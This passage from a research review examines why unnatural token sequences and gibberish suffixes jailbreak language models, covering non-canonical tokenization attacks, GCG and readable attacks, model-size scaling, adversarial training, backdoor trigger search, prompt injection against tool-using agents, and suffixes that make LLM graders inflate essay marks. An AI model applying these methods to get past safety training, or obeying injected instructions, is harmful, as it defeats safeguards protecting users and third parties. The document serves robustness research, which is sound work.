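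They first checked whether models still understand text when it is split differently. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as which vegetable people usually make french fries from, and tried 128 random splits at each distance from the canonical split. The models were Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. Fifteen questions are too few for exact figures, but the gradual decline shows that a slightly unusual split still conveys most of the meaning.

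Geh and colleagues then tried random splits of one harmful request. An automatic grader scored the replies from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to relevant replies that were not refusals. Scores tended to be lowest for the canonical split. For Llama 3, they rose as the splits got further from the canonical one, then fell again. This is probably because the model refuses when the split is close to canonical and fails to understand the request when the split is very unusual.

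Trying random splits is an inefficient way to find the range in between, so the researchers also used a search. The search starts from one split and repeatedly moves to the nearby split that makes the opening of a compliant answer most likely. The next table gives average scores on a standard set of harmful requests. FFA, the fourth method, wraps the request in a fixed, readable template meant to deceive the model.

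| Method | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, canonical split | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| Plain request, optimised split | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |

On Llama 3, changing only the split raised the score from 0.023 to 0.275, almost four times the score for GCG. But GCG scored slightly higher than the optimised split on Gemma 2, and readable attacks scored highest on both Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG, which ran for only 100 rounds, a tenth of the number Cherepanova and Zou used.

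An unusual split can also strengthen an attack that already uses readable text. On OLMo 2, adding optimised splits raised AutoDAN's score from 0.239 to 0.670. But on Llama 3, GCG combined with an optimised split scored 0.113, well below the score for the split alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's training may have included known attacks, making the model more likely to refuse prompts with a familiar kind of suffix.

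These results also suggest that unnatural sequences work more because of the kind of change they make than because they give a search more options. On Llama 3, the search over splits did better than GCG, even though it had far fewer options. A request of 60 characters can be split in at most 2⁵⁹ ways, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, and most of those splits use pieces that are not in the vocabulary. GCG can choose from about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

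### Why models can read unusual splits

Geh and colleagues explain their result by the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining covers so much text that the model learns to link a word's meaning to many of its possible splits. Safety training uses comparatively little data, all in canonical form, so the model may not refuse harmful requests that are split in other ways. This is a case of mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues described using Base64.

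Learning how tokens are spelled helps a model predict its training text. GPT-2's tokenizer makes "dictionary" a single token but splits the plural into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no token, so a model can connect them more easily if it learns which letters each token contains. Knowing the spelling may also help with misspelled words.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with the questions split into tokens at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

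| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that scored higher on normally split questions also kept more of their score when the questions were split differently. As in Geh and colleagues' test, performance declined as the splits moved further from the canonical form. The models almost always answered in normally split text, however the question was split.

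The canonical split isn't always the best. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the prompt into single characters raised accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

Zheng and colleagues' work also complicates the explanation based on pretraining. When text was split into characters, base models gave garbled replies such as "I aam glade tio hear", though they still recognised the words. When asked to repeat a single word, Llama 3.1's base version repeated it correctly 90.8% of the time and its chat version 92.0%. Neither version could reliably tell an unusual split from a real spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues think a base model treats the text as badly misspelled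 and continues in the same style, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes.

The fluent replies appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good answers. Like safety training, this stage uses far less data than pretraining, and its text is in canonical form. Yet its effect carried over to splits that were absent from the models' training data. A small amount of canonical training data therefore can't be the whole reason refusals fail to carry over.

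One possible explanation is that a model has to detect that a request is harmful to refuse it, but can answer fluently without processing the request closely. An unusual split may make the harm harder to detect while preserving enough meaning for an answer. Geh and colleagues did not run safety training on alternative splits, which would test both explanations.

### Models without a subword vocabulary

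Tokenization doesn't seem to be the root cause, because a model that doesn't cut text into word pieces can also be easy to fool. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that read its input one character at a time, and changing a single letter could mislead it. The classifier had no rare word pieces, and each text had only one possible split.

Image classifiers have no vocabulary, yet *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* notes that attacks on them, which researchers described in 2014, remain largely unsolved. The coin experiment by Wenliang and colleagues used only the symbols 0 and 1, and the best prompt was still atypical.

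These cases show that tokenization is not necessary for the general weakness. They provide less evidence about how much tokenization contributes to the weakness in large language models, since classifiers are easier to steer. A more direct test would train two language models on the same text, one with word pieces and one with single characters, and attack both with an equally strong search.

An attacker would have at least as many options if text were split into single characters instead of word pieces. With 94 printable characters, each character carries log₂ 94 = 6.6 bits, so 46 characters offer about as many possibilities as 20 freely chosen tokens. Twenty tokens of ordinary English take up roughly 80 characters, so an attacker could have as many possibilities to search with a shorter string.

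Some strings work on several models, which also suggests that the tokenizer plays a limited part. Melamed and colleagues' garbled prompts carried over from Vicuna to Gemini Pro, which uses a different tokenizer. Their effect therefore can't depend entirely on weaknesses in one vocabulary, although many of the prompts also contained readable key words.

### What the explanation predicts

A service can remove alternative splits by converting every input back to text and tokenizing it again. This works at any model size, because the model then receives only canonical tokens. Services that accept only text already do this in effect. Geh and colleagues note that this can lose information when several tokens stand for the same string, as happens in the models they tested. Retokenizing also can't protect open models, since anyone who runs one can feed it tokens directly.

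By contrast, GCG gibberish that works on commercial chatbots reaches the model as text, so it already works in canonical form. Splitting such a string in an unusual way may break it, because changing even one token often does. But that would only show that the string is fragile, and a new search could look for strings that still work when split that way.

Developers can also prevent most under-trained tokens in models of any size. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data and checking for unused tokens after a small trial run. Making the model larger is less reliable. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 462 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but in Llama 2 the number rose from 20 in the smallest model to 32 in the largest. A new tokenizer can also introduce new problem tokens.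 GPT-4o's tokenizer no longer had the old ones, but it contained others that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

Removing suspect tokens from the vocabulary should make models less erratic, but most of the gap between unnatural and fluent sequences should remain. Researchers could check this by running the same search with and without those tokens. Banning even a tenth of the vocabulary would remove only about 3 of the 299 bits of choice in a 20-token prompt, so having fewer possible prompts could hardly explain a sharp fall in success. Such a fall would mean that the search had relied heavily on the banned tokens.

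## Would larger models or more training data close the gap?

The explanations make different predictions about how the gap between unnatural and fluent sequences should change as models, training and attacks improve.

| Explanation | Larger model | More ordinary data | Adversarial training | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search room | No change in itself | No change in itself | Leaves the extra options in place | Narrows the gap if fluent searches improve most |
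| Uncovered inputs | No improvement, perhaps worse | Little change, since ordinary text contains little gibberish | Narrows it if the model's new response extends to unseen strings | Finds exceptions that training missed |
| Non-robust features | Unclear, since reading odd text better can help either side | Narrows it at first, then levels off | Narrows it for the kinds of change in the training | Packs more cues into an unnatural string |
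| Superposition | Narrows it only if width grows faster than the number of features | May widen it if the model learns more features | Narrows it | Finds stronger combinations of unrelated tokens |
| Tokenization | No change | Helps only if the tokenizer and the model share the data | Narrows it if the training includes unusual splits | Exploits more of the odd tokens and splits |

A larger model can be harder to steer without closing the gap between gibberish and fluent text. Suppose gibberish succeeds on 80% of attempts against a small model and fluent text on 40%, while the rates against a larger model are 20% and 10%. Gibberish still works twice as often, but the difference has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10, so whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. Testing whether larger models or more training data narrow the gap requires trying both kinds of input on every model,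 and many experiments use only one kind.

### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked ten Pythia models, all pretrained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and training it on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters.

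The six tasks were recognising spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match, and telling which of two words is longer. Each attack added tokens near the end of an example that the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model's answer changed.

GCG optimised ten tokens. BEAST built a 25-token suffix with a beam search that kept seven partial suffixes at a time and drew candidate tokens from a small language model. The third attack tried up to 1,280 sets of ten random tokens.

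Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the differences between sizes were smaller.

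In these searches, GCG ran for only ten rounds on film reviews, spam and passwords, and only two on the other tasks, whereas Cherepanova and Zou ran it for 1,000. Short searches keep the success rates from all reaching 100%, so any effect of model size can still be seen. But if a ten-round search fails on a large model, a longer one may still succeed.

Howe and colleagues therefore also measured how fast success rises with the attacker's computation. If p is the success rate and C is the computation, their results roughly follow a straight line:

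log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀ C + b

The slope a measures how much extra searching helps. Ten times the computation multiplies the odds of success by ten if the slope is 1, and by about three if it is 0.5. The researchers expressed C as a share of the computation used to pretrain each model, because each step of an attack takes more computation on a larger model.

Comparing the slopes for GCG and BEAST is the closest this experiment comes to measuring the gap. The next table shows how the slope varied with model size.

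| Task and models | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, Pythia | Fell | Rose |
| Spam, Qwen2.5 | Fell | Rose |
| Harmlessness, Pythia | Fell | Fell |
| Harmlessness, Qwen2.5 | Unclear | Fell |

On the spam task, extra searching with GCG helped less against larger models, while extra searching with BEAST helped more. This would narrow any lead that gibberish had, so the experiment gives some evidence that the gap shrinks as models grow. On the harmlessness task, the two attacks did not clearly diverge, so there is little evidence that the gap changes with size.

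Even this comparison doesn't test gibberish against truly fluent text. Howe and colleagues did not tune BEAST for readability, and the suffix they print opens with "Talk to me seriously" but ends in fragments of names. BEAST's suffixes raised the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in only two of 21 examples. This is weak evidence of fluency, because odd text had little effect on the score when the windows in the original texts already averaged perplexities of 22,000 to 260,000. The two attacks also differ in more than fluency, since BEAST had 25 tokens to GCG's ten and used no gradients.

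*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that stays closer to normal language by replacing words with others of similar meaning. On film reviews, the attack's success rate against the OPT family fell from 23% at 125 million parameters to 15% at 13 billion. Against the T5 family, it was 85% at 60 million parameters, 95% at 220 million and 66% at 11 billion. On a second set of film reviews, the OPT rate fell to 10% at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 19% at 13 billion.

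Comparing GCG's fall from almost 100% to under 20% with the OPT figures would suggest that the gap on film reviews nearly disappears in large models, but the T5 figures would not, because similar words fooled even the largest T5 model more often than GCG fooled the largest Pythia model. Model family matters more here than size, so results from different families can't replace a direct comparison.

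### Chatbots of different sizes

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, made a more direct comparison on three Qwen2.5 chat models. They tried GCG, PAIR (in which a language model rewrites the request) and eight templates, such as role-play and demands for a certain style. Two templates used Base64, and the rest were readable. Each attack had ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests, and another language model judged the replies. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, how many trillion arithmetic operations were needed to reach 50% success.

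| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
| 3 billion | 81% (174) | 97% (34) | 98% (13) |
| 7 billion | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |

Every attack succeeded against the smallest model, so gibberish had no advantage over readable text there. By 7 billion parameters, the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, was 24 points higher than that of GCG, which uses gradients to find gibberish strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects much better against gradient-based attacks than against readable attacks that need little compute.

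The conclusion depends heavily on the ten-step limit, because a search that short measures how quickly a method starts to work. GCG starts slowly because it changes one token per step. It began with 20 exclamation marks, so at least half of them were still there at the end. PAIR can produce a complete new prompt in a single step.

The twenty-fold rise in GCG's computation is also less impressive than it looks, because the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. A GCG step tests 128 candidates, and its gradient costs about as much as three more, so

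cost of one step ≈ 131 × 2 × parameters × tokens

With 100 tokens, this comes to about 13 trillion operations on the smallest model and 183 trillion on the largest. GCG therefore averaged about one and a half steps per request to reach 50% on the smallest model and about two on the largest. Its total compute rose mainly because larger models take more compute to run. PAIR's compute rose less because much of it is used by the 7-billion-parameter model that writes the prompts, whatever the size of the target.

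Differences in training can matter as much as differences in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after the first stage of chat training and 54% after the last. PAIR's success rate rose from 42% to 79%, so its lead over GCG grew from 11 to 25 points while the model stayed the same size.

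In other experiments, GCG itself mostly works less well on larger chat models. Among the models Cherepanova and Zou tested, this held for Llama 2 but not consistently for Vicuna. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower success as size increases and suggests that optimisation is harder on larger models, making the search more likely to get stuck. If so, working strings may be just as common in large models but harder to find. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found that optimised suffixes had negligible success against a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but its main runs generated only one suffix per configuration.

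*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) suggests instead that larger models with stronger safety training may be more susceptible because they follow instructions so readily. Its suffix attack, designed to sway groups of models that decide together, had a success rate of 89.58% with Llama 3 70B. Large models can therefore remain vulnerable to optimised suffixes, at least when the goal is to change a decision.

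### Larger models read damaged text better

When a string carries meaning in garbled form, a larger model can recover more of that meaning. Duan and colleagues gave the same garbled contexts to two sizes of Llama 3 and asked plain questions about them. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Context | Invented facts, 8B | Invented facts, 70B | Arithmetic, 8B | Arithmetic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
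| Natural text | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Optimised unnatural string | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

On invented facts, the larger model did almost as well with the optimised strings as with natural text. But its score on shuffled words rose more, from 0.29 to 0.73, so the advantage of optimised strings over shuffled words shrank from 34 points to 20. On arithmetic, that advantage grew slightly, from 32 points to 37. The larger model seems to be better at reading damaged text in general, and the results don't show that it responds more strongly to whatever the search added.

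The arithmetic scores also depend on how well each model does arithmetic. The smaller model solved only 58% of the problems in plain English and 50% of the unnatural versions, so it kept 86% of its normal score. The larger model kept 75%. By this measure, unnatural text handicapped the larger model more than the smaller one on arithmetic, but much less on invented facts.

### Strings found on one model and tried on another

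Some evidence that large models resist gibberish comes from strings that researchers optimised on small ones. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, searched for suffixes that would make Llama 3.1 8B give student essays higher marks, then tried the best one on other models. It tended to raise marks less on the larger model of each pair they compared, such as Llama 3.1 405B and 70B, or Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash.

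A suffix optimised on one model can fail on another simply because the two work differently inside. Larger models usually differ more from a small source model, so transferred suffixes would succeed less often as size increased, even if suffixes optimised directly on each model worked equally well. Yamamura and Ganguli suspect that the larger models use different internal circuits, but they lacked the computing resources to optimise suffixes on those models. Doing so would show whether the larger models are harder to steer or the suffixes just transfer poorly.

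*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a larger set of transfer results. The researchers attacked agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. They hid an instruction in something the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, and used GCG to surround it with 30 optimised tokens. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the unwanted action. The researchers then tested strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B against larger Qwen3 models.

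| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |

For strings made for one task, almost all of the drop in the rate occurs between the source model and the next one. Going from 32 to 235 billion parameters changes the rate by only 0.3 points. This pattern is consistent with weak transfer, in which strings lose most of their effect on any model other than the source. Selection also enlarges the first drop, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one search had worked on the source model. The rate for strings made for many tasks fell more gradually, so size or reasoning may have some effect of its own.

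### Training on attack strings

Adversarial training tests the idea that models are vulnerable because their training never covered such inputs. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. At most 80% of those 1,000 examples came from the pool, and the attacks became stronger each round.

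On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples stayed the same or improved in most cases. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more computation in total because each round requires more on a larger model. Small and large models improved at about the same rate, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it without extending it.

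Training these classifiers on gibberish also protected them against BEAST. At every model size, resistance to BEAST grew roughly in proportion to resistance to GCG, so the gap between the two attacks' success rates did not obviously close.

Both attacks put their tokens in the same place, so the models may have learned to give less weight to that position rather than to handle odd text in general. When Howe and colleagues moved GCG's tokens to a point 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its resistance. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that a chatbot trained to refuse requests followed by an optimised suffix remained vulnerable to prompts with a different structure.

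Random gibberish is a poor substitute for optimised strings in training. Training small models on random tokens reduced GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. If models were vulnerable only because gibberish was unfamiliar, this training should have helped much more, so the choice of training strings seems to matter.

Ehghaghi and colleagues examined the reverse case, training on readable attacks, by comparing the chat model Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version whose developers had trained it further on attacks in natural language. The success rate of PAIR's readable attacks fell from 98% to 75%, while that of GCG's gibberish strings rose from 36% to 67%, cutting PAIR's lead from 62 points to eight. The researchers attribute this shift to the mismatch between the readable training prompts and GCG's strings. The mismatch can explain why GCG's success did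 not fall, but not why it nearly doubled, so the training must also have changed the model in some way that helped GCG's search.

Removing individual strings is unlikely to be enough, because many can force the same output. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) studied a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that had been secretly trained to produce certain outputs after certain trigger phrases. A search for the triggers found strings that produced the outputs about 99% of the time. It recovered only 17% of the original triggers, against a baseline of 14%, so most of the strings it found were substitutes. Maloyan suggests that this mismatch grows with model size but did not test it.

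### Can defenders keep up?

Both sides can spend more computation, so Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker needs to keep GCG's success rate at 2% while the defender does more adversarial training. On the logarithmic scales they used, the relation is close to a straight line, which corresponds to

attack computation ≈ k × (training computation)ˢ

The constant k depends on the model, and s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. If s is 0.5, the defender has to quadruple its computation to make the attacker double its own. On spam, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model, so attackers could keep up while increasing their computation more slowly than the defender. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

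Increasing model size still helped the defender, because the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of training. Howe and colleagues think that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers to sizes that nobody tested. Their forecast is also about robustness to GCG, so even if it is right, the gap between unnatural sequences and fluent text could be any size.

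### Why resisting attacks can take more data

A classifier may need far more examples to stay accurate under attack than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. To see why, suppose each input contains 100,000 weak cues, and the correct label is +1 or −1. Each cue equals 0.1 times the label times a hidden direction (+1 or −1), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier guesses each cue's direction from n labelled examples, then multiplies each cue by its guessed direction and adds the results.

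If q is the share of directions that it guesses correctly, then

average evidence per cue = 0.1 × (2q − 1)

A single example gives q = 54%, barely better than chance. The evidence per cue is then only 0.008, but 100,000 cues add up to about 800. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 316, so the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

An attacker who shifts every cue by 0.08 towards the wrong label removes ten times as much evidence as the classifier had. To be right 99% of the time under this attack, the classifier needs 0.088 of evidence per cue, which means guessing 94% of the directions correctly. That takes about 240 examples instead of one. If the attacker can shift each cue by 0.1 or more, no number of examples is enough, because even perfect guesses give only 0.1 of evidence per cue.

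More data can thus make a classifier resistant when its cues are stronger than the attacker's changes, but not when the attacker can fully reverse those cues. The calculation applies only loosely to text, because an attacker swaps whole tokens instead of shifting every cue slightly.

There is little direct evidence about the effect of training data. Howe and colleagues cite work on images in which extra unlabelled data made classifiers harder to fool. For text, they suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data partly explain why model size mattered less in that family than in Pythia. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia, and larger models had written much of the text. But the two families also differ in design and later training. A more controlled experiment would train models of the same size on different amounts of text and attack each with both gibberish and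 fluent strings.

The content of the data can matter more than the amount. All three of Yamamura and Ganguli's best suffixes had the word "user" near the start, followed by praise or approval for the essay. That word also marks the beginning of a user's turn in the model's chat training, so the model may have treated the praise as its user's opinion instead of part of the essay.

To test this, Yamamura and Ganguli trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B twice on about two million conversations. The second run differed only in labelling the user's turn with a new token that appeared nowhere else. The suffixes raised marks much less after this run. More conversations in the old format would probably not have had this effect, since each one would have strengthened the link. Yamamura and Ganguli leave open which other weaknesses a new search would find in the corrected model.

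### Training a model to recover its prompt

Changing the training objective might make gibberish less effective without training on any attack strings. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) train a model to work backwards from a continuation to the text before it.

Ordinary training calculates gradients in order to adjust the model's weights. Gabrielli and colleagues also calculate how the loss changes with each input embedding, then pass this gradient through the model's output layer to predict the input tokens. Training minimises

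total loss = loss on the next token + 2 × loss on recovering the input

GCG uses the same kind of gradient to choose its token swaps. If that gradient pointed towards words that naturally come before a continuation, the search might drift into nonsense less easily.

The idea was tested on a tiny three-layer model trained on children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. GCG succeeded on 95.9% of attempts against the ordinary version and 82.8% against the version that was best at recovering its input. That version was almost as fluent, with a perplexity of 5.08 on normal text compared with 4.83 for the ordinary one. The strings that still worked against it were gibberish, with an average perplexity of about 11,000 under another model, compared with 17,000 for those that worked against the ordinary version. The search took about as many steps in both cases.

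In another version, the model had to predict hidden input tokens from the gradient alone, and GCG's success rate dropped to 0.8%. Gabrielli and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the whole experiment, but could not explain it. This training may have made the gradient useless for finding good swaps. If so, working strings might still exist, and a random search that needs no gradients could find them. The researchers tested neither such a search nor a fluent attack, so their results don't yet show whether this training affects the gap.

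### Frontier models and reasoning

Against agents, a fluent attack worked better than GCG even on a small model. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, in which GPT-5 wrote and refined readable instructions. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded on about 45% of attempts and GCG on 23–24%, although GCG had 800 rounds and needed more computing time per search. A version of GCG that chose its swaps at random did about as well as the original, so a lack of gradient information doesn't explain GCG's difficulty. A readable order that claims to come from an administrator apparently gives an agent a stronger reason to act than optimised noise around a plain instruction.

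Both methods did much worse on GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. TAP succeeded on nearly 5% of attempts and GCG on less than 1%. The comparison is unfair to GCG because TAP could query GPT-5 and adjust its instructions to the replies, while the researchers could only reuse GCG strings from small open models, since GPT-5's internals are not public. Those strings also succeeded less than 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the ones made for many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results can't show whether a direct search would find gibberish that works on GPT-5, which is itself no longer among the strongest models.

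Reasoning may offer some protection. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning before they answered. This lowered the success rate of many kinds of attack, in some cases almost to zero, with no adversarial training on the tasks, but there were important exceptions. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning.

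Longer reasoning could also widen the gap. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Fluent attacks consist of familiar words in familiar arrangements, so longer reasoning should improve resistance to them first. It should help less against gibberish, unless adversarial training has already made gibberish familiar to the model. To test this, researchers would need to search equally thoroughly for both kinds of string on the same reasoning model, with both short and long reasoning.
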